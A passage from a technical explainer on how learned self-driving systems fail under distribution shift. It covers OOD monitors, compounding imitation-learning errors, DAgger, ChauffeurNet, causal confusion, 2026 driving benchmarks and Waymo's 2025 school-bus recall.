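Each figure comes from 40 to 70 runs, so small differences between the two ensemble planners mean little. Both did better than the single model on every kind of road, but even the better one failed in 58% of the roundabout runs. Pessimism helps only if at least one of the available paths is safe and at least one model gives the dangerous paths a low score.

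Filos and colleagues also examined 50 crashes for each method and found that disagreement between the models four seconds before a crash was a useful warning, while the likelihood from a single model was not. In another version, the planner prompts a human driver to take over when disagreement passes a threshold, then updates its models from what the driver does. Its success rate rose with more demonstrations, but it is prone to the catastrophic forgetting described earlier.

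An ensemble takes several times as much computation as a single model. Its members also share their training data, so they can all make the same mistake. If every model learned outside New York City that a driver may turn right at a red light, they will agree on making that turn in the city, where it is illegal.

### The gradient of a self-supervised loss

A large loss would be the most direct warning for a trajectory predictor, since it means a road user did not move as predicted. But the software cannot compute this loss until the period it predicted has passed. The method in *Forecasting the Past* avoids the wait by predicting movement the sensors have already recorded.

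The software splits a road user's recent track (five seconds long in one dataset of real traffic) in half. An existing predictor with fixed parameters encodes the first half, and a small added network forecasts the second half from this encoding. The software already has the second half, so it can compute the loss L immediately. The task is self-supervised, meaning that the labels come from the recording itself.

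The warning score is the size of the loss gradient,

S = ‖∂L/∂h‖,

where h stands for the values that enter the added network's last layer. The parameters stay fixed, and the score measures how strongly the loss depends on the network's internal description of the scene.

Researchers often evaluate such scores by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar scene gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. On recordings whose test set included new cities and weather, the gradient had an AUROC of 71.0%, while the loss itself had an AUROC of 51.0%.

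One possible reason is that the gradient gives more weight to confident mistakes. Suppose the network predicts a position as a normal distribution. If the predicted standard deviation is 0.5 metres and the error is 1 metre, the gradient with respect to the predicted position has magnitude 1 / 0.5² = 4. If the standard deviation is 2 metres and the error is 4 metres, the magnitude is only 4 / 2² = 1, even though the loss is larger.

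The paper also reports results on these recordings for models based on Filos and colleagues' planner. They scored between 50.9% and 52.8%, and five models did no better than one. These scores don't necessarily show that disagreement hardly works on real traffic, because the test measured how well the models detected that a scene came from a new city or new weather. The models may have agreed in some new cities because they predicted the traffic there correctly.

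An AUROC of 71% is also far too low for an alarm. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes followed normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch only about 19% of the unfamiliar scenes. Stocco and colleagues' variational autoencoder had an AUROC of 92%, but it was tested on predicting failures in simulated bad weather, so comparing the two figures does not show which method is better.

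The gradient method did much better in a simple highway simulator, where it had to identify collisions one second in advance. Its AUROC was 96.1% at intersections, compared with 64.3% for an autoencoder that rebuilt trajectories. At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres in one second and needs 13.8 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². A one-second warning would therefore be just enough to avoid a stationary obstacle at that speed, provided the brakes acted instantly. The monitor takes about 3 or 4 milliseconds to compute each step, which adds little delay.

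A more serious problem is that unfamiliar scenes often produced smaller gradients than familiar ones in the earlier example of training data without left turns, and in similar tests without right turns or fast driving. The researchers suspect that removing so much data kept the model from training properly. If this happened in a real car, an alarm that responds only to large gradients would flag the wrong scenes. Engineers could discover the reversal only by testing the monitor on unfamiliar examples, but the monitor was supposed to work without them.

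### When detection cannot work, and when it does not matter

In 2022, Fang and colleagues asked under what conditions an algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) concludes that there may be no single algorithm that works in every scenario, though detection can be learned in some.

Training a monitor only on familiar inputs cannot guarantee that it will detect unfamiliar ones. The monitor has to accept more than the exact examples it was trained on, or it would reject every new frame, and some of the other inputs it accepts may lie outside the training distribution. If all the unfamiliar inputs on the road are of that kind, the monitor misses every one, and engineers could not have discovered this from the training data. When familiar and unfamiliar situations produce identical images, no monitor that uses only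 the image can tell them apart.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result with a weaker definition of learning. The strict definition requires a single number of training examples to be enough for every case it covers. The weaker one lets the number differ from case to case, and several of the negative results then become positive. However, a developer who does not know which case applies cannot tell whether the training set is large enough.

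Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would sometimes misjudge danger, because a driving network can handle some inputs that were missing from its training data. For example, a car may brake correctly for a pink lorry even if it never encountered one in training. In the simulator experiment, many of the "false" alarms in changed conditions occurred in rain or fog that was missing from the training data. The monitor correctly flagged these images as unfamiliar, but the driving network handled them.

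Missing an input that the model will misjudge is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. A monitor that checks only the inputs cannot detect concept shift, because the inputs may look familiar. The model can also misjudge a rare scene from its training distribution, which the monitor may not flag. Reconstruction error also depends partly on how complicated an image is, so a nearly uniform grey frame in thick fog may be easy to reconstruct, while a tree-lined street on a clear day may be hard.

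Sinha and colleagues at Stanford University therefore propose judging the whole system by asking whether the unreliable output will endanger what the vehicle is trying to do. In their example, a delivery drone will probably be fine if its camera software misses an unfamiliar kind of bird far away, but it may crash if the software misses a nearby tree. They also distinguish an occasional missed detection from a run of misses caused by a lasting condition such as darkness.

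To decide how to respond to an unfamiliar input, a car needs to combine the monitor's unfamiliarity score with distance, speed and the planned path. A car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to start braking and then slows at 7 m/s² stops in about 21 metres. If it has trouble identifying an object 200 metres ahead, it can collect images for almost 13 seconds before it has to brake. If the object is 30 metres ahead, it has less than 0.7 seconds. The same score can therefore justify waiting in the first case and braking immediately in the second. If the object is behind a wall and cannot enter the road, the car may not need to respond at all.

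This approach avoids many harmless alarms, but it makes the monitor depend on other parts of the system. If perception misses an object, the software has no distance to use. The Stanford group suggests checking the model against additional sensors, which would help in such cases, but their paper sets out research questions and does not test a monitor. They also consider provable safety guarantees virtually unattainable without restrictive assumptions, because engineers cannot list everything that affects a model's reliability.

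### What the vehicle can do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle has a safer way to continue. It can slow down and leave more space, which gives the sensors more time and does little harm if the alarm was false. Engineers could use a low threshold for this mild response and a higher one for stronger action, because braking hard at every weak alarm would risk a rear-end collision.

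A car can alert its driver to take over, but this works only if the driver is attentive and has a few seconds to react. A driverless car can switch to a simpler backup system that uses different sensors, or it can request help from remote staff, though it still has to control its own motion until they respond.

A car that stops as a last resort can be a hazard to others. A driver at 65 mph in fog that limits the view to 50 metres cannot brake in time to avoid a car stopped in the lane, and will hit it unless there is room to steer around it. Stopping on a railway crossing or just beyond a blind bend is dangerous even in clear weather.

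Pulling off the road first is usually safer, but the car then needs to find a clear space and steer into it, perhaps with the same impaired cameras that caused the alarm. In the Cruise collision described earlier, the car stopped after striking the pedestrian, then dragged her about 6 metres while pulling over. The software selected leaving the lane as the safer option without detecting that she was underneath.

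Sinha and colleagues make the same point about their drone, which should land when its object detector becomes unreliable, but not on a busy road. They describe certifying monitors and fallbacks together in complex systems as a "broadly understudied problem". Engineers would have to test each fallback in the conditions that trigger it, because a manoeuvre that is safe in clear weather may fail in fog.

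## How small errors carry a learned driver into situations it was not trained on

Some unfamiliar situations, such as fog, a new city or a loose horse, come from outside the car, but a car can also steer itself into them, even on a road its engineers recorded thoroughly in the same weather. This can happen with behaviour cloning, in which a model learns from a skilled driver's recorded actions, because each of the model's actions affects the next camera image.

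Researchers call the skilled driver the expert and the trained model a policy. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, traces the method to Dean Pomerleau's work in the 1980s. Pomerleau drove a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University while recording coarse camera images and steering angles, then trained a small neural network to predict the angle from the image.

Skilled drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few images from anywhere else. If a policy leaves the car pointing one degree to the right of the road's direction at 50 km/h, the car drifts 24 cm sideways each second. If its side starts 80 cm from the lane marking, it reaches the marking in 3.3 seconds unless the policy corrects the drift. But the policy was trained on few examples of such a correction, so its next steering angle may be worse.

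A learned driving policy causes its own covariate shift. It trains on data from the expert's positions on the road, but once deployed, it encounters the positions that its own steering produces. An ordinary held-out test can't measure this difference, because the expert also drove the car in the test recordings. Bagnell describes a racing-game policy that had nearly the same error on held-out images as on its training images, yet soon drove off the track. A much larger training set did not fix the problem.

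### Why the cost can grow with the square of the distance

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage these errors can do. Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, and the policy chooses a wrong action with average probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. Each step on which the car does the wrong thing counts as one bad step, and we assume the expert has none.

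If each error affected only its own step, the expected number of bad steps would be Tε. To find the worst case, let ε_t be the error probability at step t:

1. Until its first error, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a situation the expert could have reached. The probability that its first error comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t.
2. After that error, the car may be somewhere the expert never went, and ε gives no information about the policy's behaviour there. At worst, all the remaining steps are bad, which makes T − t + 1 bad steps including the error itself.
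3. Adding up the possibilities gives Σ ε_t · (T − t + 1). This is at most T · Σ ε_t, which equals T²ε.

If the error probability is the same at every step, the sum is εT(T + 1)/2, about half the general limit. The table uses ε = 0.0001 and ten decisions a second.

| Expected bad steps | 1,000 steps (100 seconds) | 2,000 steps (200 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Each error affects one step | 0.1 | 0.2 |
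| Each error affects 20 steps | 2 | 4 |
| The car never recovers from its first error | about 50 | about 200 |
| General limit, T²ε | 100 | 400 |

The figures of 50 and 200 are slightly too high because the sum uses an upper limit for the probability of a first error at each step. The exact values are 48 and 187. The bad steps are also spread unevenly across drives. About 90% of 100-second drives have no error at all, and the others average about 500 bad steps.

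The general limit can't be lowered without further assumptions. Suppose a policy makes mistakes only at the first step, where it takes the wrong one of two roads in 10% of drives and is lost from then on. Its error rate on the expert's recordings, averaged over 1,000 steps, is 0.0001, but the expected number of bad steps is 0.1 × 1,000, or 100.

Real driving usually allows some recovery from mistakes, so Bagnell advises reading T as the time over which one mistake can have effects, which may be much shorter than the drive. A policy that returns to the middle of the lane within two seconds belongs in the table's second row, however long the drive is.

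### Later results on the bound

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied how the cost depends on the number of recorded drives, n. They trained the policy with the logarithmic loss (the cross-entropy from the pedestrian example), summed over each drive. The probability that the policy departs from the expert at any point in a drive is then at most roughly C/n, regardless of the drive's length, where C grows with the variety of policies that training can choose from. A departure can affect at most T steps, so the expected cost is at most about TC/n, which grows in proportion to T.

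In the example, doubling the length of a drive from 1,000 steps to 2,000 raises the limit from 100 bad steps to 200, instead of 400, if 10% of drives contain an error at both lengths. This requires the error rate per step to fall as drives get longer, which is possible because longer recordings contain more labelled steps.

The result assumes that one policy handles every step, that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that some policy available to the training algorithm matches the expert exactly. Human drivers' actions vary, and drivers may react to things the car's sensors miss. Bagnell considers the exact-match assumption far too strict in general. Foster and colleagues also prove that for experts whose actions vary, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable or the expert's variation is limited in a similar way.

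Steering raises a further difficulty because an angle can be slightly wrong. In *The Pitfalls Of Imitation Learning When Actions Are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a policy's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. If every step enlarged a deviation by 5%, one centimetre would become 1.3 metres after 100 steps. Exponential growth is possible even if the expert acts smoothly and the controlled system damps disturbances. The result covers any method that learns a smooth, deterministic policy from expert data alone, so a larger set of ordinary recordings does not remove the problem.

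### DAgger: labels for the learner's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the missing examples by letting the policy drive. Their method is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert drives, and engineers train a policy on the recording.
2. The policy drives. At each step the expert supplies the steering angle they would have chosen, and the software stores it as a label without carrying it out.
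3. The engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
4. They repeat the driving, labelling and training, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

If the policy drifts towards the kerb, the new data will include images from near the kerb, each labelled with the steering angle that would bring the car back. Keeping the old examples in the training set preserves the policy's ability to drive in the middle of the lane.

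The researchers tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Each round of training added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images. Ordinary behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all much alike. Bagnell says its kart fell three or four times per lap. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

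A similar problem occurred in a Mario game. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no examples of standing right against one and often got stuck there. DAgger collected examples from those positions, and the policy learned to get free.

DAgger's guarantee depends on whether the expert could recover from the policy's mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε′ be the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. The expected extra cost is then at most

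u · T · ε′.

We can derive the bound by starting with a drive controlled entirely by the policy and giving the expert the last step, then the last two, and so on until the expert controls the whole drive. Each handover changes the expected cost by at most u times the probability that the policy and the expert choose differently at that step. Adding these limits over all T handovers gives the bound.

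With u = 20, T = 1,000 and ε′ = 0.0001, the bound is 2 bad steps. If one wrong action can send the car off a cliff, u is close to T and the bound is again quadratic in T. DAgger therefore helps much more with gradual drift than with a sudden swerve into oncoming traffic.

The error rate ε′ may also be higher than the original ε, because the same policy now has to learn recoveries as well as normal driving. The proof that DAgger finds a good policy requires a type of loss function that neural networks generally lack, but Bagnell reports that the method often works anyway. DAgger trained a small drone to fly through dense forest almost as well as a human pilot, although the drone sometimes dodged a tree, lost sight of it and then hit it sideways.

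On a public road, DAgger would require a partly trained policy to control a car among other road users. It also needs an expert who can label new situations, and a company with an archive of recorded drives can't ask the original drivers what they would have done if the car had been half a metre further left.

### ChauffeurNet: inventing the mistakes

Engineers at Waymo found a way to supply such examples without new labels from a driver. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on 30 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving. The network produced a path for the car to follow from drawings of the scene from above, which showed the road, the traffic lights, the planned route, other road users as boxes, and the car's own recent positions. Although other software handled perception and low-level control, pure behaviour cloning still failed. For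 instance, the simulated car got stuck behind or hit a vehicle parked on a narrow street when it could have edged past.

The engineers then altered some of the recorded paths by keeping the start and end fixed, moving the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction and turning the car there by up to 60 degrees. They fitted a smooth curve through the three points to create an example of a car returning to its lane after a disturbance. They discarded curves too sharp to drive and gave the altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones, so that the network would not learn to swerve.

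Software can easily redraw an overhead drawing of the scene from a new position, but producing a realistic camera image from half a metre to the side is much harder.

Some of the altered paths ran off the road or into other vehicles. The recordings contained no collisions, so the engineers added a loss that penalises them directly:

L = (1/N) · Σ B(x, y) · O(x, y).

Here B is the network's probability that its own car will cover a given pixel of the drawing, O is 1 if another road user occupies that pixel and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of pixels. The loss is zero when the car's predicted position doesn't overlap any other road user, and it rises with the overlap. Similar losses penalized driving off the road.

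With these changes, the network drove a real car and handled turns, stop signs and traffic lights. But the method covers only the deviations the engineers choose to generate, as with the synthetic weather described earlier. Bansal and colleagues expect that manoeuvres such as merging, in which other drivers respond to the car, may need reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions in a simulator and training favours those that earn a high score.

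### Causal confusion

A policy can also predict the expert's actions accurately for the wrong reason. The main example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is a car whose camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can learn to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian is ahead. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network never starts braking.

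A policy that makes this mistake can have a much lower test error than one that does not. Suppose the expert brakes for 30 consecutive frames in every 600. A policy that repeats the action from the previous frame is wrong only when braking begins and when it ends, which is two frames in 600, or 0.33%. A policy that responds to pedestrians and errs on 1% of frames would have a worse test score, although only this policy would ever start braking.

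The car's recent movement gives the same kind of clue as the dashboard light. Bansal and colleagues warn that a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car's past positions show it already slowing down. So they removed the past positions from half of the training examples, which forced the network to use the rest of the scene.

De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from another team's experiment in the realistic-looking game Grand Theft Auto V. The experiment compared two policies with the same design, but only one received the car's past positions.

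| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error measure on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The policy with more information predicted the expert's actions more accurately but drove worse. Collision counts varied widely between runs, so the difference in distance is more convincing. Causal confusion might also explain why giving the transformer 16 frames instead of one lowered its success in Mallak and Maalouf's tests, though they did not test for it.

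De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs hidden, to find out which inputs matter. They then either let it drive with different subsets and keep the subset that produces the best driving, or ask an expert about situations in which the subsets lead to different actions. The method needs far fewer expert labels than DAgger. But ten inputs already give 1,024 subsets, and a camera image does not come divided into inputs such as "pedestrian" and "dashboard light".

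### Fail2Drive: the same route with one change

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well current driving systems cope when their own actions determine what happens next. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator, and the routes average 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic settings. One uses a situation from standard CARLA or an ordinary drive, and the other introduces one of 17 kinds of change, such as a car parked at an odd angle or an animal crossing in place of a pedestrian.

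The researchers ran seven learned systems on every route, each with three random seeds. They also ran a rule-based program that they had extended to handle the new situations.

| System | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
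| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based program | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The learned systems' success rate fell by an average of 22.8%, or 15 percentage points. The rule-based program shows that nearly all the routes can be completed. It does not show that rules cope better with surprises, because its developers knew the changes in advance and the program received exact information from the simulator.

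PlanT 2.0 also receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so poor vision can't explain its failures. At roadworks, its score, which combines success rate with CARLA's driving score, fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones, whether or not something blocked the road. In another test, it swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way. TransFuser++ depended on the warning sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 when the researchers removed the sign.

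For the four best learned systems, the combined score fell by 7% when they had to slow down or stop for something that looked unusual. It fell by 34% when they had to steer around unusual obstacles, and by 54% when they had to do something absent from their training, such as wait at a completely blocked road. All four drove into walls across the road. Most of the walls had a picture of a road printed on them, but TransFuser++ hit walls even though its lidar measured them.

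The 54% figure probably overstates the effect of unfamiliarity, because some of the unfamiliar routes are also harder. The familiar routes matched with the wall, the blocked road and the pedestrians walking in the lane have no obstacle. The 34% figure is better evidence, because both routes in each of its pairs require the car to steer around something.

### Shift & Drift: new cities and disturbed controls

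In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five planners that receive a map and the positions of other road users. The learned planners were trained on nuPlan, a dataset recorded in the United States and Singapore. The researchers converted drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into 1,182 new scenarios, many crowded with pedestrians and cyclists. In each scenario, the planner controlled one car for 15 seconds.

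The table gives the results when the other road users replay their recorded movements. The overall score runs from 0 to 100 and drops to zero for a serious safety violation. Progress is the distance the planner covered relative to the recorded driver.

| Planner | Score in familiar places | Score in new scenarios | Progress in new scenarios | New scenarios without an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
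| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50% | 89.3% |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.3 | 34.0 | 36% | 86.0% |
| PLUTO (imitation with rules) | 92.9 | 36.7 | 39% | 89.0% |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49% | 78.9% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93.9 | 72.6 | 83% | 89.3% |

Canevaro and colleagues conclude that rule-based planning loses progress but has the fewest collisions. Their results support a narrower claim, because they tested only one rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, and it tied with CaRL on collisions in the first version of the test. In a second version, where other vehicles reacted to the car by following simple rules, PDM-Closed avoided at-fault collisions in 90.1% of scenarios, against 89.3% for PLUTO and 84.4% for CaRL. Its lead over PLUTO was about nine scenarios.

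A car that covers half the distance has fewer chances to hit something. In the first version, PDM-Closed and CaRL had the same collision rate, but CaRL made about two-thirds more progress. A planner that causes a collision in one out of ten 15-second scenarios is unsafe by any ordinary standard, even in difficult scenarios.

The benchmark's other half tests recovery from small errors directly. The researchers added random disturbances to the planner's acceleration and steering commands. The disturbance was independent at every step in one version and changed gradually in the other, where its correlation time of half a second meant it could push the car in the same direction for several steps, as a crosswind might.

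At the strongest setting, independent disturbances in familiar places reduced the three imitation planners' scores to between 52 and 68. Gradual disturbances reduced the scores to between 43 and 63, although by the paper's formula these disturbances were only about half as large at any given moment. Gradual disturbances push steadily in one direction, so their effects add up, while those of independent disturbances partly cancel. In one example, the Diffusion Planner drifted from the middle of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic. Under gradual disturbances, PDM-Closed's score fell to 70 and CaRL's fell only to 87.

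According to Canevaro and colleagues, the imitation planners had trained on artificially disturbed examples, the same general remedy as in ChauffeurNet. This training evidently did not cover disturbances that last for several steps. CaRL may have been resilient because it practised in a simulator where its errors had consequences. But its training also rewarded progress, safety and comfort, much as the benchmark does, and the researchers say they can't yet separate these explanations.

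### From simulators to roads

Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road, and they do not claim that their results transfer directly to real driving. Even the claim that it is necessary is debatable. CARLA contains a small set of objects and standard layouts, so a system trained there may rely on traffic cones because it never encountered roadworks without them. The same network trained on varied real recordings might not rely on them. The size of the drop in performance therefore depends on CARLA's training data as well as on the systems.

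Shift & Drift uses real traffic, which makes its street layouts and crowds more realistic, but the planners receive positions without perception errors, and the disturbances do not copy any particular car's hardware. Other road users that replay a recording may drive into a car that a real driver would avoid, and those that follow simple rules can behave unrealistically in other ways. With rule-following traffic, even exact replays of the recorded human drives had at-fault collisions in 22% of scenarios, because the surrounding vehicles no longer moved as they had in the recording.

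The way errors build up is more likely to carry over to real roads than the percentages are, because it requires only that a policy's actions affect its later inputs, as they do in every car. How far errors build up there is harder to measure. When a safety driver takes over from a drifting car to prevent a crash, no one finds out whether the policy would have recovered.

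## Waymo and stopped school buses: a software update and its repair

A planner that drifts in its lane changes its own later inputs. Engineers can also change a planner's inputs by updating another component, even if the roads and the planner stay the same. A Waymo recall may be an example. In autumn 2025, after Waymo updated the software that predicts what other road users will do, some of its cars drove past school buses that had stopped for children.

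An American school bus at a stop flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Drivers have to stop and wait until the bus turns off the lights and folds in the arm. Passing a bus with its stop arm out is illegal in every state.

### An older rule and a new predictor

Waymo explained the fault in its defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its software to keep cars from holding up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. If a car was in a bus's way, the software could move the car.

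This feature caused no known problem with stopped school buses until the software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Afterwards, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes classified itself as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

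Waymo does not explain how the new method differs from the old one, but an invented example shows how such a change can cause trouble even when both predictors are accurate. Suppose a school bus stands for 30 seconds at each stop, and a car arrives at a random moment. The old predictor estimates the probability that the bus will move off within five seconds, which is 5/30, or 17%. The new one uses a ten-second window and correctly gives 33%. The planner assumes that its car is in the way whenever the probability exceeds 25%, a limit suited only to the five-second predictions. The car therefore waits with the old predictor and drives on with the new one.

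If x is the sensor data, f the predictor and g the planner, the car's action is g(f(x)). Replacing f changes the distribution of g's inputs but not the distribution of x. If engineers trained g on the old predictor's outputs, g's inputs now differ in distribution from its training data, and studying the roads would not reveal this shift.

The type of shift depends on whether the planner receives the state of the lights as well as the probability. If it receives only the probability, the correct action at 33% has changed, because that number used to indicate a bus closer to leaving than it does now. This is concept shift. If it also receives the state of the lights, the correct action for "lights flashing, car in the way" is still to wait, and only the frequency of that combination has changed, which is covariate shift. Waymo's description fits the second case better, because the cars were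 yielding to the bus before they moved. On this reading, the software had always ranked the two duties wrongly, but they rarely conflicted before the update.

All of this is an interpretation, because Waymo does not state whether the predictor or the planner learned from data, and the recall report does not mention training data. If engineers wrote both by hand, the fault was an ordinary mismatch between two programs, like the earlier mix-up of Celsius and Fahrenheit.

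In either case, engineers could easily miss the problem if they tested the new predictor alone, because stopped school buses are rare and hardly affect the average error, like the foggy frames in the pedestrian example. They would have to run the new predictor and the planner together on recorded encounters with school buses and look for changed decisions. If the car wrongly drives on in 1% of encounters, they need about 300 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

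Such a fault takes much longer to show up in ordinary driving. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so they drove roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and the end of the repair. Waymo links 12 traffic tickets from that period to the fault, or one for every 1.5 million miles. Tickets undercount these events, because buses in most places have no camera to record them.

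### Eight weeks to a repair

The first event that Waymo traces to the fault happened on 22 September 2025. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had folded in its stop arm. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and it did not lead to a ticket.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
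| 22 September | First known event |
| October | Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, PE25013 |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a repair ahead of its normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The repair reaches all affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district reports 19 violations |
| Early December | Waymo records the district's buses in a car park |
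| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a wrong answer from a remote worker |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006 |

NHTSA began its investigation because of a news report about a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street to the right of the bus, crossed in front of it near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* dates this to 22 September, the same day as the event in Waymo's chronology. The manoeuvre looks different, and no public document establishes whether the two were the same event.

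Waymo first attributed the Atlanta event to visibility rather than prediction. A spokesperson quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* said that the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. A car that cannot detect the signals needs a different repair from one that recognises them but still moves.

The repair addressed the second problem. The updated software no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo mentions other improvements around school buses but does not report changing the predictor back. Correcting the rule has an advantage over correcting the predictor, because the car should now wait even if a later version again mispredicts what the bus will do. But the rule works only if the software detects that the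 signals are active.

### The count in Austin

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras on all its buses. A contractor reviews the footage and passes likely offences to the district's police, who mail a ticket to the vehicle's owner. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week.

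Waymo's 12 citations cover at most 12 of these, so at least seven had another cause or were missing from its count. The two counts also cover different periods. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the district's videos begin on 19 August, a day before the date of the faulty release and about a month before most cars had it. Any violation from those first weeks would be hard to attribute to the new predictor.

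Five of the 19 incidents came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". These five incidents do not prove this, because all 19 happened by 14 November and some cars did not receive the repair until 17 November, so the cars involved may not have had it yet. Waymo's assurance was still premature, since it had only begun sending out the repair on 5 November.

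The later violations are harder to explain this way. By mid-January the district had counted 24, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates four of them to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, well after the repair. Still, the rate may have fallen. The district counted four or five new violations between 17 November and mid-January, when the old rate would have produced about eight, allowing for roughly three weeks of holidays. If the rate had not changed, a total that low would still occur by chance 10% to 20% of the time.

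The evidence of a decline after mid-January is stronger. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported on 9 March that the district had issued 25 tickets in all, one more than the total in January. At the old rate, the total would have risen by about 11. The number of Waymo cars near Austin's buses may also have changed, and the count does not show whether new software, better remote assistance or different routes caused the decline.

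Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) that the November updates had raised performance "to a level better than human drivers". The district had issued more than 7,000 tickets to all drivers by January. If these cover the same months as Waymo's 24 tickets, Waymo received about 0.34% of the total. Its cars did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.34% of encounters with stopped school buses. NHTSA has asked Waymo how often each of its cars encountered a stopped school bus, but the answer is not public. The comparison would also need to separate the weeks before the repair from those after it.

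Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. About 98% of the people who received a ticket in the first semester did not receive a second, while the violations by Waymo's cars continued. "The Waymos were not learning," he told The Texas Tribune. The 98% figure does not prove that tickets teach people, because it compares individuals with a fleet, and many drivers rarely meet a school bus and would not have been caught twice anyway. Still, Pickford identified a real difference, since a ticket may change how one person drives the next day, while a fault in a fleet's shared software persists in every car until engineers release a new version.

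The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. This would have narrowed the operational design domain to exclude the hours when the cars were most likely to meet a school bus. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent software fixes sufficient. The demand would have suspended service for about eight hours a day, but it would have prevented the violation of 12 January, which happened at 7:55 a.m.

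### Four hours in a car park

In early December, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, offered Waymo his buses and a car park for further tests. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session. Waymo told FOX 7 it was collecting data "of various light patterns and conditions".

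Collecting data on a known weakness can be far more efficient than waiting for examples to appear in traffic. At 30 frames per second, one camera on each of the two cars would record 864,000 frames in four hours. Staff can turn the lights on and off, so the correct label for each frame is known. They can change only the signals, which stops a network from using the background as a clue. The cars can record each bus from the side, the front and behind, including angles like the one Waymo blamed in Atlanta.

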